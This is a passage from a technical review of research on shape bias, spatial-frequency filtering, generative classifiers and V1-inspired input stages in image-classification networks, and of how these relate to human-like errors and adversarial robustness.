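Networks also contain more shape information than their answers suggest. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal responses of ordinary networks to cue-conflict images. At the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, these classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50, they identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Shape was harder to recover from the later layers, which turn these responses into an answer.

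A prior for shape is therefore easiest to introduce through the training images. However, the network with a shape bias of 62.2% was less accurate on ImageNet, falling from 76.6% to 71.1%. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but shape bias is a poor explanation for most of that gain, because color distortion alone raised accuracy on sketches to 28.1% with a shape bias of just 25.8%.

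### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Stylising photographs makes texture useless, but it also makes the training images much more varied. Either change could explain the lower error on corruptions. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects using edge maps, black-and-white outline drawings computed from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture, but they add no variety of style.

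They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. They trained every network except the baseline first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows how each network classified 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and the network's average accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions.

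| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

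Mummadi and colleagues argue that training on edge maps produced a stronger shape bias than training on stylised photographs, but much lower accuracy on corruptions. The network trained on edge maps did give more shape answers, 46 against 34, but it also gave 15 texture answers, so its shape bias was weaker by the usual ratio, which counts both.

Other comparisons in the table support the same conclusion on both measures. Compared with ordinary training, training on edge maps greatly increased both the number of shape answers and the ratio, but slightly reduced accuracy on corruptions. Of the five altered kinds of training, the blended images gave the highest accuracy on corruptions and the lowest values on both measures. Every network trained on stylised images did better on corruptions than the two that weren't. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.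 Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

The answer counts come from only 100 images, so small differences mean little, but the researchers found similar results with 200 classes and with larger networks. The experiment refutes the general claim that more shape bias brings more robustness to corruptions. Another way of using shape might still help, since a network that has learned from clean outlines may be easily confused by noise that breaks them up.

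Mummadi and colleagues also found that ordinary networks contain features that survive distortion. They took a network trained on normal photographs and used blurred images to adjust only the scale and offset settings of its normalisation layers, leaving its filters unchanged. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network was adjusted on the same distortion it was tested on, so this isn't a general remedy, but it suggests that ordinary training gives robust features too little weight.

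In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for a relationship across a wider range of training methods, including altered images, stylised images, learning without labels and adversarial training. They compared 48 existing ResNet-50 networks rather than changing shape bias themselves. The networks differed only in how they were trained, and none had used extra data.

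Networks with a higher shape bias were consistently less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Among networks trained without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar images, but not significantly with accuracy on corrupted images or with adversarial robustness. Sketches and paintings lack the usual textures, so shape bias should help somewhat there.

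Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness to attack peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. However, these networks differed only in the kind and size of perturbation used in training, and the size could have affected both shape bias and robustness without either affecting the other. The study is correlational throughout, so it also can't rule out a causal effect hidden by other differences between training methods.

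### Faults in the test images

Conclusions about shape bias also depend on whether cue-conflict images measure it properly. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some of these images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when people agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect textures that people couldn't identify.

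The measured preference for shape also depends on which answers are allowed. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks on cue-conflict images. When all the ImageNet classes were allowed, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21% on average. When the researchers allowed only the classes in the test, these averages rose to 20% and 30%. Calculated from the averages, shape's share of the combined shape and texture answers rose from 16% to 40% with no change in the networks.

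As a replacement, Kim and colleagues made 6,000 images that each show only one cue. Ten of the classes have distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. A network scores 1 on an image if it ranks the correct class first among all classes, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/r if it ranks it r-th. These scores are averaged for each cue. An ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no preference on this test. Texture contributed 49% of its combined score, compared with 77% on cue-conflict images.

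Adversarial training raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on preference in the new test. It also didn't improve the separate scores for shape or texture. Models trained with methods that improved both scores tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

The new test also has weaknesses. Shape and texture come from different classes, so a difference between their scores may partly reflect which classes a network recognizes more easily. Kim and colleagues also judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method. Their comparisons concern accuracy on ordinary images, so they don't restore support for the claim that shape bias protects against corruptions.

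### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to forcing a choice between cues. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which might have prompted them to choose by shape.

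Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid was meant to disrupt the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid was meant to disrupt the shape of the parts too. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. The twenty human participants chose from written class names, not icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on unaltered images.

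| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, the form of small parts, and that the preference for texture reported in earlier work was really a preference for this kind of local detail.

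But the shuffle was the stronger alteration. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, nearly identical smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also adds artificial edges where the squares meet. The larger loss therefore doesn't prove that shape matters more to the network than texture.

Comparisons between observers are safer because they all saw the same alterations. Every alteration hurt the basic ResNet-50 more than it hurt people. This evidence suggests that people's advantage comes from being able to manage without either cue, which is different from preferring shape. Modern training brought the same architecture much closer to people, although some of its methods, such as hiding parts of training images, resemble the shuffle.

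The cue a network relies on also varies with the subject of its training images. ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy when the images were smoothed than those trained on everyday photographs, and most of those trained on medical images relied heavily on colour. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that the training images matter more than the architecture.

### Using the arrangement of parts

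A network could identify an object by shape without using how its parts fit together, because the outline of an ear may be enough to identify a cat. Kim and colleagues found signs of this. The classes whose shapes networks recognised well in cue-conflict images tended to be the ones they recognised well in edge drawings, but not the ones they recognised well in silhouettes. This suggests that the networks' shape answers depend more on local contours than on the overall outline.

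Geirhos and colleagues approached the same question with BagNets, networks that examine small square windows and combine the evidence from each, so they can't use any arrangement that extends beyond one window. A BagNet with windows of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. When both were trained and tested on stylised images, the BagNet reached only 10.0% and the ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Stylised images thus force a network to combine information over larger distances. But a BagNet with windows of 33 × 33 pixels reached 48.9% on stylised images, so fairly small regions still contain much of what a network needs.

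Mummadi and colleagues cut 644 images into squares and shuffled the squares within each image. All the networks in this comparison had classified the intact images correctly. With a 4 × 4 grid, a network trained on ordinary photographs still classified 41.9% of the shuffled images correctly, compared with 35.6% for one trained on stylised photographs and 28.4% for one trained on edge maps. The network trained on edge maps seems to have depended most on an intact arrangement, though the new edges between squares may have confused it more than the others. Even if it did rely more on arrangement, it had the lowest accuracy on corrupted images of the six networks in the earlier table.

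Shuffling can't show how much people rely on arrangement either. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when images were shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid, probably because a single large square can contain a whole head or wheel. A better test needs objects whose identity depends on how the same kinds of parts fit together. The five-bar figures of Malhotra and colleagues come closer. People kept relying on the arrangement of the bars, while even a network already trained to use shape switched to a more predictive feature once the training images contained one.

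## A prior for low spatial frequencies

Blurring a photograph removes fine detail, including most of an object's texture, but usually preserves the object's overall shape. A network that relied on coarse detail might therefore use shape more, even without training on stylised images. Blurring is also a very simple prior, since its only setting is the width of the blur. It has brought some networks' errors much closer to people's, but has helped less against adversarial attacks.

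### Images as sums of waves

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves, which look like soft-edged parallel stripes. Each wave has a spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles across the image), a direction, an amplitude (how strongly the stripes differ in brightness) and a phase (where the stripes lie). The Fourier transform computes these values from the pixels, and the inverse transform rebuilds the image from them. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Researchers often group frequencies into octaves, each spanning a doubling in frequency, such as 28 to 56 cycles or 56 to 112.

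In photographs, the low frequencies have by far the largest amplitudes. The phases determine where waves line up to form edges. Scrambling the phases while keeping the amplitudes produces a cloudy pattern with as much coarse and fine detail as before but no recognisable object.

A low-pass filter reduces the amplitude of the higher frequencies. The usual one is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, using weights that follow a bell curve. It multiplies the amplitude of each wave by

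exp(−2π²σ²f² / N²)

where σ is the width of the bell curve in pixels, f is the wave's frequency in cycles per image and N is the width of the image in pixels. With σ = 2.5 and N = 224, a wave of 10 cycles keeps 78% of its amplitude, one of 28 cycles keeps 15%, and one of 56 cycles keeps less than 0.1%.

### Contrast sensitivity

The human visual system also filters images. To measure this, experimenters show a person a striped pattern and lower its contrast until the stripes are barely visible. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast, so a person who needs a contrast of 1% to see the stripes has a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function gives this value for every spatial frequency. Frequency is in cycles per degree of visual angle, because sensitivity depends on the size of the stripes on the retina.

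When people have plenty of time to view a striped pattern, they are most sensitive to contrast at about 3 cycles per degree and less sensitive for coarser and finer stripes. The eye's imperfect optics, its limited density of photoreceptors and later neural processing all reduce sensitivity to fine stripes. When the pattern appears only briefly, sensitivity peaks at a lower frequency, and the contrast sensitivity function looks more like a low-pass filter.

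In the standard recognition experiment, each image covered 3 degrees, so a peak at 3 cycles per degree corresponds to 9 cycles per image. The screen could show stripes as fine as about 43 cycles per degree, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). A network receives the finest detail in an image at full strength, while a person who sees the image for a fifth of a second gets very little of that detail.

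Contrast sensitivity concerns how faint a pattern people can detect. It doesn't show which frequencies they use to recognise an object.

### Which distortions the preference helps

Networks can classify images using only low or only high spatial frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only low frequencies remained and the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour. It reached 50% when only high frequencies remained, leaving fine detail that people can hardly see. Because high frequencies help predict the label, ordinary training can lead a network to use them.

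To find out which frequencies a corruption affects, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Blur mostly changes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones.

On CIFAR-10, both adversarial training and training with random noise made networks less sensitive to high-frequency disturbances and more sensitive to those at the lowest frequencies. The networks became more accurate on noisy images and on many blurred ones, but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe contrast reduction, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. Putting a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network produced the same pattern of gains and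 losses. A preference for low frequencies therefore protects a network against some corruptions but makes it more vulnerable to others. AutoAugment, which trains a network on a mix of image alterations, improved accuracy on nearly every corruption.

Frequency also doesn't fully predict which distortions a network will handle. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency but not its spatial structure. The network was 46.3% accurate on the heaviest real fog, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network, and it was worse even on the lightest fog.

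### What robust networks rely on

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) asked whether a preference for low frequencies could explain why some networks are robust. They made hybrid images by combining the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They then moved the cutoff frequency between the two until a network was equally likely to name either picture. A network with a lower reversal point needs less of the low-frequency picture to classify the hybrid by it.

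The reversal point was at 0.53 of the highest frequency for an ordinary network and at 0.37 for one that had also learned to imitate activity in the visual cortex of mice. The second network was also more robust. The smallest perturbation that fooled it averaged 3.09/255, against 1.34/255 for the ordinary one. A network guided by monkey recordings gained less robustness (2.64/255 against 1.93/255) and shifted less towards low frequencies. Li and colleagues suspect that the monkey cortex also encodes robust features that are not low in frequency.

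They found the same preference in nine CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks or corruptions. To impose this preference directly, they put a fixed blur of σ = 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network with the blur in place. Its robustness was comparable to that of the other robust networks. The blur is strong for a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide. Relative to image width, it is about four times as wide as a 2.5-pixel blur on a 224-pixel image. Across blurs from 1 to 3 pixels, both too much and too little blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

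The pattern was weaker on ImageNet. Two adversarially trained networks preferred low frequencies but were less accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary network, perhaps because they were already much less accurate on clean ones. The results for other robust networks also differed more from those of networks with a simple blur than they had on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues therefore call for a better and more principled prior than the low-frequency preference.

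### The band people use to recognise objects

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which frequencies people and networks need by adding noise to one frequency band at a time. Noise should make recognition harder if it falls in a band the observer relies on, and have little effect otherwise. Psychologists had already used this method, called critical band masking, for sounds and printed letters.

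The experimenters converted 1,100 ImageNet images to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%. They left some images without noise and added noise to the rest, at one of four strengths and in one of seven octave-wide bands centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Fourteen people sorted the images into 16 classes with no time limit. For each band, the experimenters estimated the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The width of the curve at half its height is the observer's bandwidth.

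The human bandwidth was 1.00 octave, and people were most sensitive to noise at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found a similar bandwidth for letters and striped patterns, but Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wider one for photographs, which contain objects and parts of many sizes. All 76 networks they tested had at least twice the human bandwidth, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise can therefore disrupt networks at frequencies where it hardly affects people.

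Part of this difference may come from how the width is calculated. If the strongest noise in a band leaves an observer above 50% accuracy, the fit treats that band as unaffected. An observer who tolerates noise well in general will have more such bands and so can appear more selective.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise together explained 51%. Among adversarially trained networks, however, the more adversarially robust ones had wider bands, further from the human width. These networks shared one architecture and differed in the amount of adversarial training, so the training probably widened the band. That would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to the lowest frequencies.

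Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. Their own comparison gives the idea little support, since greater robustness came with wider bands. Testing it would require changing which frequencies a network uses and then attacking the network.

### Generative classifiers

Separate research seemed to show that human-like vision required a different kind of learning. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only to tell classes apart. A generative model learns what images look like well enough to produce them. Since the nineteenth century, some vision theorists have argued that the brain recognises things by working out what in the world could have caused the image on the retina, which requires a model of how images arise.

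Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image models into classifiers without any further training. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the researchers add random noise to it and have the model remove the noise, guided by the text "A bad photo of a dog". They repeat this for each of the other classes and choose the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original:

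answer = the class y with the smallest average of w_t × ‖x − x̂(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the picture, x_t is the picture with noise of strength t, x̂ is the model's reconstruction, and w_t is a weight for each noise strength. The average is over many random draws of noise. The third model, Parti, assigns a probability to an image given a text, so classes could be compared directly.

On the 17 sets of images from the 2021 comparison with people, Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, against 96% for people. Its error consistency of 0.31 was higher than that of any earlier network, including ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, which scored 0.26. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions usually lacked texture and suggested that removing noise makes a model focus on low frequencies. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn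 from, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, with almost no change in accuracy. Adding the noise to the test images as well raised shape bias to 78% but cut this network's accuracy from 57% to 43%.

Their results only partly support the idea that generative learning makes errors more human-like. Stable Diffusion's error consistency was 0.26 and Parti's was 0.23, both below the 0.28 of CLIP, which does not generate images. Imagen also differed from the other two in input resolution. It received every image at 64 × 64 pixels, while Parti received 256 × 256 and Stable Diffusion 512 × 512. An image 64 pixels wide can't hold more than 32 cycles, so the resizing acts as a low-pass filter.

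### Blurring the test images

Wolff and colleagues tested whether this filtering could account for Imagen's results. They removed high frequencies from the test images before classifying them with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a version of CLIP, whose weights they left unchanged. In one condition, they shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels, as for Imagen, and enlarged it again. In another, they applied Gaussian blur of various widths. For the human comparison, they used existing data from people who had seen the images without added blur.

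The table compares the results. The figures for Stable Diffusion and Parti come from Jaini and colleagues, and the rest from Wolff and colleagues.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96 | 72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.26 | 93 | 69 |
| Parti | 0.23 | 92 | 58 |
| CLIP, unaltered images | 0.28 | 60 | 78 |
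| CLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91 | 75 |
| CLIP, blur of σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 96 | 72 |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95 | 73 |

Shrinking the images was enough for CLIP to overtake Imagen in error consistency. With blur, the gap to people was 0.06, half of Imagen's gap of 0.12. The gains appeared across all 17 sets of images. Shape bias kept rising as the blur widened, but error consistency peaked at 2.5 pixels and then fell, as the images lost information that people use.

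Filtering raised shape bias and error consistency in almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tried, including ordinary convolutional networks. The effect was strongest in versions of CLIP that divide images into small patches. With a blur of 3 pixels and no extra training, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80%, slightly higher than that of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained and tested with diffusion noise.

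Wolff and colleagues also had an algorithm search for the best filter. It adjusted the strength of each frequency in each direction separately, to try to make CLIP right on the images people tended to get right and wrong on the others. The result was again mostly a low-pass filter, and its effect on images looked the same as that of the 2.5-pixel blur. But the filter had 12,544 adjustable values, and the benchmark has fewer than 12,000 images. They both fitted and tested the filter on all of these images, relying on smoothness and sparsity constraints to limit overfitting. The score of 0.38 is therefore probably higher than it would be on new images, though the filter's general shape is more trustworthy.

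The blur width of 2.5 pixels has a similar problem. The researchers chose it for its score on the same benchmark, so it does not count as fixed in advance under the definition used here. Shrinking images to 64 × 64 pixels is better evidence for a simple prior because that size came from Imagen, and it still raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35.

### The match to human contrast sensitivity

The best evidence that the filter resembles human vision comes from a contrast sensitivity curve that nobody had fitted to the recognition data. Wolff and colleagues took a 1979 formula for contrast sensitivity, adapted it to a 200-millisecond display, and filtered the test images with the resulting curve. CLIP's error consistency rose to 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the best blur. The calculation involves some extrapolation, because the original measurements used moving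 or flickering stripes, whereas the recognition experiment showed still photographs that appeared and disappeared abruptly.

They also compared the curve with Gaussian filters and found the closest match at a width of about 2.5 pixels, which also maximised error consistency. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the best width fits only slightly better than the others they plotted and none fits closely. The weighted error ranged from roughly 0.46 to 0.51, on a scale where peak sensitivity is 1.

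Wolff and colleagues conclude that blur works because it gives a network about the same information that reaches a person's visual cortex. Showing people photographs for longer would test this further, because contrast sensitivity then peaks at an intermediate frequency, so a different filter should work best. But people make fewer errors with more time, and a larger share of those errors are lapses of attention, so there would be fewer useful errors to compare.

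The result seems to conflict with the frequency band that Subramanian and colleagues measured in people, which runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image. A 2.5-pixel blur leaves only about 2% of the amplitude at 40 cycles per image, the middle of that band. The filter that makes CLIP's errors most like people's therefore removes almost all of the frequencies that seemed most important to people.

Differences between the two experiments could explain this. People had unlimited time in one and 200 milliseconds in the other, and finer detail becomes more visible with time. The noise experiment ran online, without a laboratory's fixed viewing distance, so patterns with the same number of cycles per image could differ in size on the retina. Adding noise to a band is also a different test from removing it, and Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods gave different results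 for people. An observer might manage without a band by using the others, yet still be confused when that band contains misleading patterns. Until someone runs both tests under the same conditions, neither result establishes a single "human" range to build into a network.

### The trade-off between accuracy and consistency

Blurring made CLIP less accurate, and the drop from 78% to 72% brought it to the human level. That also raised the ceiling on its error consistency, which depends on how close the two accuracies are. Wolff and colleagues worked out how much agreement is possible at each level of accuracy. They rewrote error consistency as

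κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

where p is the model's accuracy, q is a person's accuracy, and r is the share of images that both get right. For the earlier example of a person with 90% accuracy and a network with 80%, who are both right on 76% of images, this gives the same κ of about 0.31.

For fixed p and q, κ rises in proportion to r. An ideal imitator with a given number of right answers should therefore be right on the images that people most often get right, with a small adjustment when people differ in accuracy. Wolff and colleagues found this ideal pattern of right and wrong answers for every possible number of right answers, repeated the calculation for each distortion and strength, and combined the results into a frontier that no model can exceed.

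The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the limit falls as accuracy rises, reaching 0 for a model that is always right. The maximum of 0.674 is well above the 0.43 between people because a model imitating them can follow the majority. Suppose three people each differ from the majority's results on two images out of ten, and never on the same image. Any two of them then differ from each other on four images, but a model that follows the majority differs from each person on only two.

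Matching human accuracy does not by itself explain the gain in error consistency from blurring. Imagen and the version of CLIP that Jaini and colleagues tested both had an accuracy of 71%, but their error consistencies were only 0.31 and 0.28. These are averages over many conditions, so part of the gain could still come from matching human accuracy more closely on particular distortions.

Wolff and colleagues think the trade-off has a more basic cause than how κ is calculated, because a machine that beats people must use information that people don't. Their argument is reasonable for information the eye never receives. It also means that a better model of human vision can be a worse classifier, so the unblurred CLIP is the better choice for someone who only needs correct labels.

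### Changing only the training objective

Low-pass filtering weakens the case that Imagen's results come from generative learning, but such learning may still contribute. Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 93% and 92% with inputs of at least 256 × 256 pixels, so shrinking images to 64 × 64 can't explain their bias. The three models also differ from CLIP in architecture, size and training data.

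In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept these other factors fixed. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network both classifies images and measures how plausible they are. The network computes a score for each class, as an ordinary classifier does. Comparing the scores gives the probability of each class, and adding up their exponentials gives a measure of how plausible the image is. A setting α determines how much training rewards each task. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only which images are plausible.

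They trained networks at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six tests: how similar two distorted patches look, how glossy a surface looks, how opinions divide on ambiguous images, which distorted images are hard, whether shape or texture decides the answer, and which parts of an image matter. On every test, the network closest to people had an intermediate α, between about 0.3 and 0.8.

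This consistency is less surprising on the tests that require a class label, because a fully generative network (α = 1) never learns to classify. Shape bias in fact rose steadily with α, and Chang Ortega and colleagues left the fully generative network out of part of that analysis because its score was unreliable. The better evidence is that adding some generative training to a pure classifier improved its agreement with people on all six tests.

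The best of these networks reached a shape bias of nearly 70%, well above that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The training objective can therefore affect shape bias even when architecture, data and image size stay the same. The networks' error consistency remained below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which learned from far more data. Blurring is thus not the only way to make a network rely more on shape. The result is still compatible with the filtering account, because the experiment doesn't show whether generative training works by making a network use lower frequencies.

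### Training networks towards a frequency band

None of these experiments on agreement with people tested resistance to attack. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested it in ResNet-18 networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes. The study began with brain-guided networks, which learn both to classify images and to imitate recordings of human brain activity. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, especially when the recordings come from later visual areas.

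To find out which frequencies a network relies on, Shao and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations against it and measured their strength at each frequency. If a perturbation's size is limited, an attacker should concentrate it on the frequencies that affect the network most. Across ten networks, they then compared the change in perturbation strength in each band with the gain in robustness, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

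| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Correlation with gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks that the human band is the source of robustness. Robustness rises from the networks guided by early visual areas to those guided by late ones, and any other property that changes steadily along this series would also correlate strongly with robustness.

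A causal test requires changing the frequencies directly, so Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain recordings and replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with altered versions. They scrambled the phases only outside a chosen band. The amplitudes stayed the same, but only the chosen band still contained useful structure. For one group of networks, the intact band was the human band, and for another it was the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more groups had broader low-frequency ranges, taken from the blurs of earlier studies, that overlapped with part of the human band.

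Networks trained towards the human band became less robust than ordinary networks, and the larger share of altered images reduced their robustness further. If the human band were responsible for robustness, these networks should have gained the most. An analysis of new perturbations confirmed that the training had made them rely more on the human band, as intended. Networks trained towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Training towards both the human band and the lowest frequencies again reduced robustness, even though it produced a frequency profile closer to that of the brain-guided networks.

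The brain-guided networks became considerably more robust with only a small change in their use of frequencies, while the networks trained towards low frequencies changed much more and gained little robustness. Shao and colleagues found no improvement in robustness when they blurred training images instead of scrambling phases.

They also ran the reverse experiment, scrambling one band and leaving the rest intact. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The human band therefore seems to be neither sufficient for robustness nor especially necessary. Most of the frequency-trained networks also resembled human brain activity no more than ordinary networks did. A change in which frequencies a network uses is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like features, since many different patterns can occupy the same frequency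 band.

These conclusions apply to one small architecture and to a preference the networks learned from altered images. A filter built into the network might work differently, as it did for Li and colleagues. Shao and colleagues warn that a fixed filter changes the gradients that attacks use to find perturbations, which can make a network seem more robust than it is. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by running several attacks through the blur and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

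### Agreement with people and resistance to attack

The two 2026 results on frequency are compatible because the studies used different interventions and measured different outcomes. Wolff and colleagues filtered the images given to trained networks and measured whether the networks made the same errors as people. Shao and colleagues changed what networks learned, then tested them on unfiltered images and measured how well they withstood attacks.

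Removing information that people don't have helps a network agree with them. If a network classifies a badly distorted image of a dog from fine fur detail that a person can't see in 200 milliseconds, the two will differ on that image. Blurring leaves the network with roughly the same evidence as the person, so it is more likely to fail on the same images. The distortions in this test are fixed and were not chosen to exploit the network.

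An attacker who knows about the blur can adapt by putting the whole perturbation budget into coarse patterns that pass through it. A blur of 2.5 pixels removes nearly all of a perturbation at 56 cycles per image, but it leaves 78% of the amplitude of one at 10 cycles. Blurring may give some protection by limiting the attacker's choices, but it doesn't change how the network responds to the remaining frequencies. If the network's answer depends on patterns at those frequencies that people ignore, it is still vulnerable.

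Wolff and colleagues did not test their blurred CLIP against adversarial attacks, so its robust accuracy is unknown. Shao and colleagues also did not measure whether their networks made the same errors as people.

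## Input stages modelled on the eye and early visual cortex

Blurring copies only one thing that the eye does to an image. Other input stages copy more of early vision, such as the filters and noise of V1, the uneven sharpness of the retina, or the shifting views that eye movements produce. An otherwise standard network then learns from the stage's output instead of the raw pixels. Even without adversarial training, each of these designs has made networks harder to fool. However, some early tests used very small perturbations, and others used attacks that the design hampered. The networks were much less robust in stronger tests.

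### A fixed model of V1

The V1 design began with a correlation reported in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared 30 networks trained on ImageNet with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks whose internal responses better predicted the recordings also tended to withstand small attacks better (r = 0.85). The correlation was 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks in the sample.

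They then replaced the first layers of standard networks with a model of V1, the VOneBlock, which stays fixed while the rest of the network learns. The combined network is called a VOneNet. An image goes through three steps in the VOneBlock.

The first step applies 512 Gabor filters at every point of a 56 × 56 grid. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σ_x² − y²/2σ_y²) × cos(2πfx + φ)

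Here x runs across the stripes and y along them, f is the spatial frequency, φ sets where the light and dark stripes fall, and σ_x and σ_y set the size and shape of the patch. The filter responds strongly to edges or stripes of matching orientation and width. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from the distributions earlier researchers measured in V1.

The second step imitates two types of V1 cell. Half of the channels act as simple cells, which pass on positive responses and turn negative ones into zero. The other half act as complex cells, which each combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. When stripes in the image shift sideways, the two responses vary like cos θ and sin θ. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the sum of their squares stays the same. A complex cell can therefore detect an edge without registering its exact position.

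The third step adds noise. A real neuron responds differently each time it receives the same image, and the variance of its spike count is about equal to the mean. The VOneBlock imitates this by adding random noise to each response, with variance equal to that response. It also scales the responses to average 0.324 spikes, to match recordings over 25 milliseconds. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, which is larger than a single unit's response. Later layers therefore have to combine many units to get a reliable answer. The noise is present during both training and use.

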